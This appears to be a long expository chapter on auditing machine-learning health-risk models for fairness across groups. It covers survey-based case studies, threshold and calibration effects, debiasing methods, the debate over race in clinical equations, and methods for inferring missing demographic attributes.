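Few surveys include enough cases to compare a model's sensitivity reliably across intersecting groups, such as poor women of one caste. Suppose a test set has 11,000 adults, of whom 44% are overweight, and the auditor divides them by five levels of wealth, four caste categories and sex. The 40 groups would have about 120 overweight adults each on average. Even if the model's true sensitivity were 64% in every group, the highest and lowest measured sensitivities would typically differ by about 19 percentage points by chance. Clustering and unequal group sizes would make that difference larger.

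An auditor can reduce the problem by choosing a few intersections in advance, or by pulling each small group's error rate towards the average, as in small-area estimation. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proposes a single test of the average gap among the worst-served groups and derives the sample size the test needs. A positive result is evidence that the model serves some groups badly, but identifying those groups reliably takes more data.

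### Childhood anaemia in Nigeria

*Predicting Childhood Anaemia in Nigeria* (Ja'afar and Uthman, 2025) used the 2018 Nigeria DHS to predict which of 13,136 children aged 6–59 months had haemoglobin below 11 g/dL. The inputs described the child, mother and household, and the area's poverty, rainfall, temperature, vegetation and livestock. Extra Trees, which averages many decision trees with partly random splits, performed best of the 16 algorithms tested, with an AUC of 0.83, a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 63%.

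Ja'afar and Uthman then compared the AUC across groups.

| Attribute | Highest AUC reported | Lowest AUC reported |
|---|---|---|
| Region | South-south, 0.85 | North-east, 0.79 |
| Household wealth | Richest fifth, 0.86 | Poorest fifth, 0.80 |
| Ethnicity | Igbo, 0.84 | Hausa/Fulani, 0.81 |
| Sex | Boys, 0.83 | Girls, 0.82 |

Chance could explain some of these gaps. If each figure comes from the 30% of children held back for testing, a standard approximation that ignores clustering gives a margin of error of about 4 points for both the wealth and the ethnic gap. The six-point gap between the richest and poorest children exceeds this margin, but the three-point gap between Igbo and Hausa/Fulani children does not. If clustering doubles the variance (a design effect of 2), the wealth gap becomes borderline.

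All the figures may also be too high, because Ja'afar and Uthman split the children at random. With about nine children per cluster, a typical test child had six neighbours in the training data, perhaps including a sibling. These neighbours had the same rainfall and temperature values, which a flexible model could use to identify the cluster, as in Osung's study.

Two results are consistent with the model recognising clusters. The algorithms best able to memorise clusters did far better, with AUCs of 0.83 for Extra Trees and 0.79 for random forests, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for four linear models. The ten most important inputs also include daytime land temperature, even though it averaged 32.2°C for anaemic children and 32.1°C for the rest. A real but complicated effect of temperature could also explain this, so the results do not prove that the model recognised clusters.

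An auditor could test whether Extra Trees relies on recognising clusters by repeating the analysis with whole clusters held out and everything else unchanged. If the AUC fell sharply for Extra Trees but not for the linear models, cluster recognition would be the likely reason. The gaps between groups could also change, because recognising a cluster helps most where its children are alike. As a stricter check, Osung held out one region of Nigeria at a time. Boosted trees then averaged an AUC of 0.628, compared with 0.671 for logistic regression.

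The outcome label needs checking too. In this sample, 59.4% of children were anaemic, but Ja'afar and Uthman cite a national figure of about 68%. They describe the sample figure as consistent with national estimates and do not mention using survey weights.

### Overweight in India

In *Evaluating algorithmic fairness of machine learning models*, Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used data on 55,647 adults aged 45 and over from the 2017–18 round of LASI to predict who was underweight, who was overweight (a body mass index of at least 23, the Asian cut-off) and who had a large waist. Their main model was LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, and they compared its errors across castes and across fifths of the sample ranked by spending per person.

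| Outcome | Poorest fifth: sensitivity | Poorest fifth: specificity | Richest fifth: sensitivity | Richest fifth: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overweight | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Large waist | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The model missed 63% of the overweight people in the poorest fifth. In the richest fifth, it wrongly flagged 49% of the people who were not overweight.

The figures for overweight are almost the same as in the invented example above, in which the model was perfectly calibrated for both groups. The likely cause is that a single threshold was applied to groups with different prevalence. Based on the numbers Lee and colleagues report, about 61% of the richest fifth were overweight, compared with 40% of everyone else. In a group where a condition is common, more people have predicted risks above the threshold. Some of them have the condition, which raises sensitivity,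 and some do not, which lowers specificity.

If the model had less information about poor people, both rates would tend to be lower for them. This may be part of the explanation in LASI, since the predicted risks of overweight people and others overlapped more in the poorest fifth. Calibration within each fifth would help to distinguish the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues did not measure it.

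Osung found the same pattern of errors in the food insecurity model. In the north-east, where 75% of households in the test data were food insecure, sensitivity was 0.85 and specificity was 0.41. In the north-west, where 62% were food insecure, sensitivity was 0.62 and specificity was 0.67. Osung did report calibration for this model, and average predicted risk was within about three percentage points of actual prevalence in every group tested.

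The LASI study has several weaknesses. Lee and colleagues split people at random, so a married couple could be divided between the training and test data. They did not use survey weights, and they left out people with missing answers, about 14% of those otherwise eligible. Their confidence interval for sensitivity in the poorest fifth, 0.33 to 0.41, may be too narrow if they did not account for clustering, but no plausible design effect could explain a gap of 47 points.

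### Should every group have the same threshold?

The right threshold depends on the harm each kind of error does. Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021), in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, contrast tests for strep throat and HIV. A false positive for strep throat leads to antibiotics, so doctors may prefer to catch every case. A false HIV diagnosis can bring stigma and distress, so a clinic may accept more missed cases to avoid false diagnoses.

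For a calibrated model, the threshold that minimises total harm is

harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

A threshold of 50% gives equal weight to missed cases and false alarms. If a missed case is three times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold should be 25%. If these harms are the same in every group, the best threshold is also the same, although sensitivity will then differ between groups with different prevalence.

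This argument for a single threshold fails if a missed case does more harm in one group than in another. A rich person whom the model misses may soon have a check-up anyway, while a poor person may not see a doctor for years. That difference justifies a lower threshold for the poor. The argument also fails if the model is badly calibrated for one group, or if the outcome label misses more of that group's cases.

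### Methods for narrowing the gap

To reduce the differences between groups, Lee and colleagues tried methods that act before, during or after training. They judged each method by how much the AUC, sensitivity and specificity varied across castes and spending groups, and by the typical level of each measure.

| Method | What it changes | Result in LASI |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact remover | Inputs, so that their distributions are more alike across groups | Little change |
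| Reweighting | The influence of each training record | Little change |
| Separate models | Trains one model for each group | Little change |
| Exponentiated gradient reduction | Training, by penalising violations of a fairness rule | Smaller gaps, but much lower AUC and sensitivity |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training, by penalising predictions from which a second network can guess the group | Smaller gaps, but much lower AUC and sensitivity |
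| Reject option classification | Decisions close to the threshold, in favour of the disadvantaged group | Smaller gaps, sometimes with lower overall performance |
| Equalised odds post-processing | Some decisions at random, at a different rate in each group | Smaller gaps, sometimes with lower overall performance |

Reweighting multiplies the influence of each training record by

P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

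In the invented example, overweight people would get a training weight of 1.26 in the poorer group and 0.83 in the richer group, which makes the weighted prevalence of overweight 48% in both. A model that learned from this altered prevalence would tend to overestimate risk in the poorer group and underestimate it in the richer group.

Equalised odds post-processing changes a model's decisions without changing the model. In the same example, the most accurate way to equalise the error rates is to clear a random 39% of the flagged people in the richer group and flag a random 23% of the unflagged people in the poorer group. Sensitivity is then 51% and specificity 70% in both groups. The clinic finds 55 more overweight people in the poorer group but 192 fewer in the richer one, and the share of correct decisions falls from 70% to 61%.

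Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in LASI, where the two methods that change decisions raised the results of the worst-served groups and lowered those of the best-served. Both methods require the clinic to know each person's group. Part of the loss from adversarial debiasing may instead come from replacing LightGBM with a neural network, since neural networks did worse in this study even without any fairness adjustment.

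Lee and colleagues recommend fairness techniques "such as the Disparate Impact Remover", although it brought minimal improvement in their own tests. If a gap comes mainly from the threshold, a developer should first check calibration and reconsider the threshold. If the model has too little information about a group, better inputs or more training cases from that group are more promising than changing decisions at random.

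### What an error gap reveals about proxies

A gap in error rates does not prove that a model relies on proxies. In the invented example, suppose the predicted risk depends only on diet and exercise, and people with the same diet and exercise have the same risk in both groups. The model then does not use a guess about anyone's wealth, yet its sensitivity differs by 47 points between the groups.

Pfohl and colleagues propose controlled comparisons to investigate such gaps. The auditor reweights the test population to match one group on some characteristic, then compares the reweighted population's error rates with that group's. If the richer group in the example had the poorer group's mix of predicted risks, its sensitivity would also be 37%, so the difference in predicted risk explains the whole gap.

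Matching on the inputs instead gives some evidence about proxies. If an unaware model's performance still differs between groups after matching, people with the same inputs have different outcomes in different groups, which is one of the two conditions for proxy reliance. Pfohl and colleagues tried this with US census data. Differences in inputs explained much of the gap between ethnic groups when the model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted public health insurance. Adding ethnicity to the inputs also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group. However, matching can miss a badly fitted model, because such a model can perform equally poorly for everyone with the same inputs.

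Equal error rates do not rule out reliance on inferred group membership either. Equalised odds post-processing can completely close a gap in error rates without changing the model's predicted risks or any inference about group membership reflected in them.

A model can even be well calibrated because it relies on proxies. In the earlier example, an illness affects 20% of people in female-headed households and 10% in male-headed ones. If the inputs contain no information about the head's sex or the illness, an unaware model predicts the average of about 13% for everyone, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. If the inputs identify the head's sex perfectly, the model predicts 20% and 10% and is calibrated in both groups.

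## Deciding whether to include a protected attribute

A developer whose survey data include sex or ethnicity has to decide whether to use it as a model input. Including it can make predictions more accurate, but clinics would then have to ask patients for it and let it affect their care.

Developers have four options:

- Include the attribute. Predictions can then match the actual risk in each group, provided the outcome label is equally accurate for every group.
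- Remove it. Nobody has to ask about it, and two patients who give the same other answers get the same prediction. But the model may infer the group from proxies, and it will misjudge a group's risk if the other inputs don't account for the difference.
- Replace it with a measured cause of the difference, such as neighbourhood deprivation. Researchers first have to know the cause, and the survey has to have measured it.
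- Include it in training and average it out of the predictions, as in Lindholm and colleagues' correction. The predictions then contain no guess about anyone's group, but they can be too high for one group and too low for another.

Some researchers would remove the attribute and also block its indirect effects through other inputs. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (*Designing Equitable Algorithms*, 2023) object that under one prominent causal definition of fairness, the only permissible algorithm is often one that makes the same decision for everyone, whatever their risk.

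### Diabetes predictions with and without ethnicity

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, compared aware and unaware models on NHANES data from 2011–18. Their sample was about 18,000 non-pregnant adults aged 18–70 with a body mass index between 18.5 and 50. The unaware model predicted diabetes from age and body mass index, and the aware model also used race and ethnicity.

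About 1% of the people to whom the unaware model gave a 1% risk had diabetes, but the rate was about 2% among the Asian Americans given that risk. The model also underestimated risk for black and Hispanic adults and overestimated it for white adults. Just under 1.5% of white adults with a predicted risk of 2% had diabetes. The aware model's predictions were close to the actual rates in every group.

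These errors matter because published guidance suggests screening people whose risk is above about 1.5%. The unaware model predicts a 1% risk for roughly a million Asian American adults. If 2% of them have diabetes, clinics that followed the model would not offer a test to about 20,000 people with the disease.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues use the same data to describe two typical patients. The unaware model predicts a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian American with a body mass index of 21.5 and does not recommend a test, although the actual risk for such patients is close to 2%. It predicts a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 and recommends a test, although the actual risk is 1.3%. Overall, the unaware model fails to recommend screening for nearly 14% of Asian adults who could expect to benefit from it, and recommends it for about 9% of white adults who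 could not.

Coots and colleagues then tried to correct the predictions without using ethnicity by adding sex, height, weight, waist size, highest past weight, family history of diabetes, depression, income, health insurance and food security. The predictions were still miscalibrated, so these inputs neither measured whatever raises Asian Americans' risk nor identified ethnicity well enough for the model to infer it. Averaging ethnicity out would not help either, because everyone with the same age and body mass index would still get the same prediction.

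### Why so few decisions changed

To find out how much patients would gain from the aware model, Coots and colleagues set the cost of a screening at 1 and the benefit of detecting a case at 70. On average, screening a person with risk p is then worth

70 × p − 1

The expected net benefit of screening is zero at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%, which Coots and colleagues call the point of indifference. If a screening costs $100, including time off work, the Asian patient with a 2% risk comes out about $40 ahead on average, and the white patient with a 1.3% risk loses $9.

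The last column below divides each group's average gain by the share of its members whose screening decision changed.

| Group | Same decision from both models | Average gain per person | Gain per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.70 | about $48 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 | about $23 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 | about $1 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 | about $1 |

The average gain across the whole population was about $1.50 a person. Most people's risk is far enough from the threshold that correcting the prediction does not change whether they are tested. For example, someone whose predicted risk rises from 5% to 8% gets a test either way. The decision changes only for people near the threshold, and for them the benefit of a test is close to its cost.

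The average understates the gain for Asian Americans. When the aware model changes the decision for an Asian adult, the benefit is nearly half the cost of a screening. Even a gain of $1.50 per person totals $300 million across 200 million adults. These amounts depend on rough assumptions, in particular that detecting diabetes is worth the same at every age and in every ethnic group.

### When care is rationed

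The gains are larger when a clinic can't treat everyone who would benefit. Suppose a clinic has one test left for two patients. The unaware model estimates a 6.5% risk for a white patient and 5% for an Asian patient, but their actual risks are 5% and 8%. A clinic relying on that model would test the white patient. Testing the Asian patient instead is worth 70 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 2.1, or $210, because both patients are far above the point of indifference and whichever one isn't tested misses a valuable test.

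Coots and colleagues considered a budget that allows screening only the half of Americans at highest risk, which corresponds to a threshold of about 6%. They estimate that the aware model's benefit to minorities would then be about ten times as large.

### Heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) applied the same reasoning to three more diseases. They used NHANES data for heart disease and breast cancer, and data from a trial with about 54,000 participants for lung cancer. About 90% of the trial's participants were white, so the researchers reweighted the trial data to match the US population.

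The researchers started from "aware" models, which use race as an input, that doctors already used. To obtain "unaware" predictions, which don't use a person's race, they averaged each person's predictions for the different races, weighted by how common each race is among people with the same other risk factors. Unlike Lindholm and colleagues' correction, this imitates a model trained without race.

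| Disease | Risk threshold | Same decision from both models | Net benefit of the unaware model, per 10,000 people | Extra benefit of the aware model, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

An extra benefit of 2 per 10,000 is worth as much as treating two more people who need it, at no cost. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. The gain was again much larger under rationing. If only the quarter of adults at highest risk of heart disease could get statins, which lower cholesterol, using the race-aware model would increase the benefit to black patients by about 80 per 10,000.

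A developer can make the same comparison on held-back survey records. Write A and U for the decisions of the aware and unaware models, with 1 for "treat" and 0 for "don't treat". Let t be the threshold, y the outcome label (1 or 0) and w the survey weight:

gain = Σ w × (A − U) × (y − t) / Σ w

The label y should come from the data, but Coots and colleagues assumed that the aware models' predictions were correct and in effect used them in place of y. Under that assumption, the aware model can't do worse than the unaware model, because it recommends treatment exactly when its prediction exceeds t. Their figures help judge how large the gain could be, but they are not evidence that the aware models are more accurate.

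Coots and colleagues warn that including a protected attribute can make label bias worse. Diabetes goes undiagnosed more often in Asian adults than in white adults, so a model trained on diagnoses would underestimate Asian adults' risk more if it used ethnicity as an input. Developers should therefore check the label for bias before adding the attribute.

### A model of missed dental care

A model may predict almost as well without the protected attribute if its other inputs already predict the outcome well. *Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Predicting Foregone Preventive Dental Care* (Schuch, Furtado and colleagues, 2023) is based on 2016 to 2019 data from 32,234 adults in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), which follows some NHIS households for two years. The models used 50 answers from the first year to predict who would have no preventive dental care, such as a cleaning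 or a check-up, in the second. The researchers trained the models on two groups of households and tested them on a third, recruited later.

Schuch and colleagues' full model used boosted trees and had an AUC of 0.84. When they removed race and ethnicity, the AUC was still 0.84. Removing age or income made almost no difference either. They also trained a separate model for each racial and ethnic group.

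| Group | Adults in the survey | AUC, full model | AUC, separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 16,503 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Hispanic | 7,681 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Black | 5,138 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Asian | 1,935 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Other or multiple | 977 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Separate models did not help the minority groups. The AUC fell most in the two smallest groups, although the confidence intervals overlap, probably because their models had the fewest training cases. The last group combines American Indians, Alaska Natives and people of several races, so even a separate model treats very different people as one group.

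Race was among the most important inputs in the full model by SHAP value, but removing it barely changed accuracy, apparently because other inputs supplied much the same information. The most important of these was whether the person had missed preventive dental care the year before, which reflects cost, distance and habit, regardless of what causes them.

The study does not establish whether removing race was harmless. Schuch and colleagues compared AUC, sensitivity, specificity and precision, but not calibration, the measure on which the diabetes model failed. They also trained their models without survey weights.

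Schuch and colleagues conclude that the full model is biased against minorities, but different rates of missed care can explain part of their evidence. At the standard threshold, sensitivity was 94% for black adults and 79% for white adults, while specificity was 40% for black adults and 78% for white adults. In the training data, 78% of black adults and 56% of white adults had missed care, so a single threshold would produce this pattern even in a well-calibrated model. The choice of threshold can't explain the gap in AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

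### The case against race as an input

In Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, the physician LaShyra Nolen describes using a heart-risk calculator with the prompt "Black, White, or other?" Doctors had to ask patients or guess. Nolen argues that race has no scientific basis as a risk factor and that using it allows old ideas about Black inferiority to be treated as biology.

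Critics also worry that such calculators stigmatise patients. A doctor who sees the estimated risk rise when the race field changes may conclude that the cause is genetic, and a patient may trust the clinic less. Coots and colleagues accept that this could outweigh the benefit of an aware model. Suppose being asked about race led one black adult in 1,000 to avoid screening, and that these people had a 6% risk of diabetes. Each would lose 70 × 0.06 − 1 = 3.2, or $320. Averaged over all black adults, the loss is 32 cents, eight times their average gain of 4 cents from the aware diabetes model. Among Asian adults, whose average gain is $7.70, about 24 in 1,000 would have to avoid screening to cancel the gain. A proper comparison would require measuring how patients react.

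Racial categories are also crude. Suppose half the people in a category have a 3% risk of diabetes and half have a 1% risk. An aware model estimates a 2% risk for all of them and recommends screening everyone, including the half who don't need it. But an unaware model might estimate a 1% risk for all of them and screen nobody. With the values used for diabetes, screening everyone gains each higher-risk person $110 and costs each lower-risk person $30, so using the crude category still does more good than harm. More detailed categories would do better if the survey had enough people in each.

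A third objection is that race is a proxy for social causes, such as poor housing or worse medical care, which a model should measure directly. Including race also treats the present effect of those causes as fixed, although it may shrink as conditions improve. Defenders of models that include race reply that a patient's higher risk is real whatever its cause, and that ignoring the risk doesn't remove the cause. The diabetes analysis supports this reply, since income, insurance and food security did not correct the predictions. But it supports using race only until researchers find better measures. Better prediction also can't remedy every disparity. Black American women get breast cancer less often than white women but have a 40% higher death rate from it, and predicting who will get the disease can't correct that difference.

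### Removing race from kidney equations

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of US medical specialties and institutions have abandoned tools that use race as an input. Estimating kidney function is one of the best-documented cases.

The race term in the 2009 equation, which raised black patients' estimated kidney function, could delay their transplants. US patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls below 20, as *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains. If the race term raises an estimate by 16%, a black patient has an estimate of 22 when a white patient with the same creatinine, age and sex has an estimate of 19. The black patient can't start to accumulate waiting time until their kidneys get worse.

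A task force of two US kidney organisations spent ten months comparing alternatives, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. It recommended the 2021 equation, which researchers had refitted without race. Deleting the race term without refitting would have applied the formula for non-black patients to everyone. A refitted equation is a compromise between the groups, so it can be wrong for both. *CYSTATIN C* notes that the 2021 equation tends to overestimate kidney function slightly in non-black people and underestimate it in black people.

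A better blood test can avoid this compromise. Creatinine depends on muscle mass as well as kidney function, while cystatin C, another blood marker, depends less on muscle mass. An English study, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, found no evidence that equations using cystatin C were less accurate for any ethnic group. The 2021 equation based on creatinine alone was less accurate for black participants than for white ones. A US meta-analysis, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations using both markers had the same average error for black and non-black people, although the estimate for black people was much less precise.

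From June 2022, US transplant programmes had to use race-free estimates of kidney function for new patients. This did not restore the waiting time that black patients already on the list had lost, so a later policy required programmes to correct it. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that more than 21,000 candidates had waiting time restored between January 2023 and June 2025, a median of 1.7 years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* links the correction to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates.

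The correction depended on old laboratory records. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 109 of 274 eligible black patients at one hospital regained waiting time, while 104 lacked the necessary documents. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have also adopted the new equation unevenly.

The adjustment for race in the kidney case lowered black patients' priority for care, which is why the case seems to contradict the finding that aware models help minorities when care is scarce. It raised their estimated kidney function and so moved them down the queue for transplants, whereas using race to predict heart disease raises their estimated risk and moves them up a queue for treatment.

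Lung screening poses a similar problem if eligibility depends on how many years of life a scan is likely to save. A model that includes race can deny scans to people because their group has a shorter life expectancy and therefore fewer years to gain. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* compares two remedies, using NHIS data on people who have smoked. The first refits the model without race. The second calculates a minority patient's life expectancy twice, once with the patient's own race and once as if the patient were white, and uses the higher figure. This second method uses race only when doing so helps the patient, but the clinic must still record it.

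### Removing race from heart-risk equations

In March 2026, a new US cholesterol guideline replaced the 2018 version (American College of Cardiology, 2026). Doctors now estimate heart risk with the PREVENT equations, which leave out race, keep sex and add kidney function. The older equations were separate for black and white patients. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that they also overestimated present-day risk by 40–80%.

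The guideline lowers the treatment thresholds because the new estimates are lower. According to Khan and Eaton in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, it recommends treatment at a ten-year risk of 5%, down from 7.5%. It also considers treatment reasonable from 3%, and for some adults under 60 with a high 30-year risk.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new rules to 24,199 NHANES participants aged 30–79. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of each group that takes statins or qualifies for them.

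| Group | Firm recommendations only | Including treatment that is "reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |

Black adults lose the most under the firm recommendations and gain the least under the wider ones. Diao and colleagues think removing race is the likely reason, since the old equations gave black adults a higher risk. The new equations also use newer data and different inputs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing race. For the same reason, Nolen's remark that the science "got more accurate" once race was gone does not show that removing race improved accuracy.

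Losing a recommendation harms only people who would have benefited from treatment. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* found that, in a multi-ethnic US study, 25 of the 506 people who would lose their recommendation (4.9%) went on to have a heart attack, stroke or similar event. That is close to the new 5% threshold, so on average these people had little to gain or lose. But the figure combines all ethnic groups and could hide a higher rate among black participants. Black Americans die of heart disease more often than white Americans and already get statins less often, so underestimating their risk would be especially harmful.

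PREVENT has an optional input, a deprivation score for the patient's postcode, that could partly replace race. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, used it for nearly all of 50,123 patients in Tennessee. Among those not taking statins, replacing the old equations and threshold with PREVENT and a 3% threshold would reduce the number of eligible black patients by 4.7% and increase the number of eligible white patients by 32.7%. The deprivation score lowered risk estimates only for non-black patients, so it narrowed the gap without raising black patients' estimates. The score can also act as a proxy for race, since race can be inferred from US postcodes. Britain's QRISK3 calculator uses both neighbourhood deprivation and the patient's own report of ethnicity.

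Ancestry also remains part of US practice. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) lists "higher-risk ancestry" among the factors that doctors should consider for patients with a risk between 3% and 5%. This moves the judgement from a published formula, which an auditor can test, to individual doctors, who may weigh ancestry differently.

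### Sex, disability and sexual orientation

The argument for removing race applies less strongly to sex. Both PREVENT and the 2021 kidney equation keep sex as an input because it directly affects hormones and muscle mass. Most clinics already record sex, so using it reveals little new information. Removing the column from a DHS file would also rarely hide a person's sex.

Sex can still be too crude a category. A transgender man who takes testosterone may fit neither the male nor the female formula for creatinine, and cystatin C could help for the same reason as with race. Sex can also be supplemented with more specific information, such as early menopause and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Khan and Eaton list both among the factors that can justify earlier treatment. A model that receives only "female" has to give women with and without these conditions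 the same risk.

Disability is hard to treat as one attribute because a yes-or-no column combines blindness, memory loss and difficulty walking, which affect health differently. Developers will usually do better with the separate answers, because difficulty walking can affect diabetes risk through lack of exercise, while blindness may mainly affect whether someone can reach a clinic. Schuch and colleagues included disability and sex among their 50 inputs but never tested a model without either, so their results don't show what effect removing them would have.

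Rationing creates the greatest danger for disabled people. If a hospital gives priority to patients with the most years to gain, an accurate model that includes disability status may rank disabled patients lower because some disabilities shorten life. Removing disability status would not solve this if the remaining inputs reveal who is disabled. As with lung screening, the hospital has to decide whether years gained is a fair basis for priority.

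Surveys often measure a more direct cause of risk than sexual orientation. HIV risk depends on sexual behaviour, partners' infection status and the use of protective medicine, not on how someone identifies. A model with those inputs can account for the risk of a man who has sex with men but calls himself straight, and it need not assign a high risk to a gay man who has no partners. Discrimination or family rejection may be the relevant cause of depression, but few surveys measure them, so leaving out orientation could conceal a real difference in risk.

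Recording sexual behaviour instead of sexual orientation does not protect privacy, because a man's answer about male partners reveals much the same thing. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a clinic may do better to offer an HIV test to everyone who attends. This requires more tests, but the clinic does not have to predict anyone's risk or record their partners.

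## Auditing when the protected attribute is missing

Every comparison so far required knowing who belongs to which group, at least in the test data. Often nobody has that information. The survey may have dropped the question, or a clinic that uses the model may never have asked its patients. An auditor then has five options, listed here in order of preference:

1. Ask a sample of the people affected, with their consent.
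2. Link their records to another source that holds the attribute.
3. Run the model on a different survey that recorded the attribute.
4. Estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group.
5. Report the range of results that the available data allow.

Asking people for the missing attribute, linking to other records and using another survey all rely mainly on self-reports. Estimating the attribute replaces self-reports with a guess. Reporting a range of possible disparities avoids the guess, but the range is often too wide to act on.

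### Asking people

Bogen (2024) reports in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* that experts strongly recommend self-reported data. Auditors don't need an answer from everyone, but response rates tend to be low, and some communities decline to answer more often than others. In *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care*, a study of a large Massachusetts insurer, only 19% of members had reported their race.

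When many patients don't state their ethnicity, an audit is biased if the model performs differently for those who do and those who don't. Suppose a model detects 80% of diabetes cases among minority patients who trust their clinic and 50% among those who don't, with equal numbers of cases in each group. The true detection rate is 65%. If 40% of the trusting patients and 10% of the others state their ethnicity, the audit will give a rate of 74%.

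Changing who asks for data can make people more comfortable sharing it. Bogen cites Microsoft research in which people with disabilities were most comfortable sharing data when disability organisations were directly involved in collecting it.

### Linking records

In *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026) linked the medical records of 5.86 million US patients to their census and survey answers. The Census Bureau matched people by details such as name, birth date and Social Security number, then replaced these with an anonymous code before the researchers saw the data.

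The medical records lacked race and ethnicity for 19.3% of patients, including 39% of Pacific Islanders and 18% of white patients. Among patients with this information in both the medical records and the census, the two sources differed for 8.0%. When the researchers used the census categories instead of those in the medical records, the rate of diagnosed type 2 diabetes rose from 13.7% to 17.0% among Pacific Islanders and fell from 12.4% to 11.5% among white patients, widening the gap from 1.4 to 5.5 percentage points.

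Ouyang and colleagues don't treat the census answers as the truth. Among people who appeared in two recent Census Bureau collections with similar questions, 5.1% had a different race recorded in each. Hospital records can be much worse. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* found that one US health system had recorded the wrong race for as many as one in five children.

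Public survey microdata contain no names, so usually only the survey agency can link them to other records. Matching also fails more often for some communities, such as those where many people share a few surnames.

### Using another survey

A clinic that doesn't record ethnicity could audit its diabetes model by running it on NHANES respondents, whose ethnicity and blood test results are on file. The survey must have recorded all the model's inputs the same way the clinic does, from people similar to the clinic's patients. This tests only the model, so it wouldn't show whether the clinic's staff measure blood pressure less carefully in one group. In Rwanda, where the DHS does not record ethnicity, an auditor would need another survey that does.

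### Inferring race from a surname and an address

US lenders, insurers and health researchers often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines two kinds of census data: the racial make-up of each common surname and the racial make-up of each small area. For each person, the auditor takes four steps:

1. Look up the share of people with that surname who belong to each group, P(r | s).
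2. Find the share of each group's national population that lives in the person's area, P(g | r).
3. Multiply the two figures for each group.
4. Divide each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to one.

As a formula, this is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

where the sum covers all groups. Suppose 60% of people with a surname are white and 40% are black, and one in every 100,000 white Americans and six in every 100,000 black Americans live in the person's area. The products are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the probability that this person is black is 2.4 / 3.0, or 80%. A later version, BIFSG, multiplies in the first name as well.

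The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives with the same surname often live near each other, which violates this assumption. The surname table also omits rare names. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), it covers about 90% of voters. For the rest, the estimate depends almost entirely on address.

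BISG needs names and addresses, so a clinic or survey agency can use it, but a researcher with only public microdata can't. It also needs name tables that few countries outside the US have. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, replace these tables with short lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. Their main method then uses each group's share of the population in each region to convert how closely a name resembles those listed into probabilities of group membership. It worked well for religious sects in Lebanon, but a country that doesn't count its ethnic groups would lack the regional shares.

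### Why this does not work for disability or sexual orientation

Auditors can't use surnames to infer who is gay or disabled, because families don't pass on either characteristic with their name. Neighbourhoods are also rarely divided by sexual orientation or disability as they are by race. Other clues, such as lists of household members and Medicare coverage before 65, identify only some gay or disabled people. It is also unclear who should count as disabled, since standard sets of survey questions produce very different disability rates.

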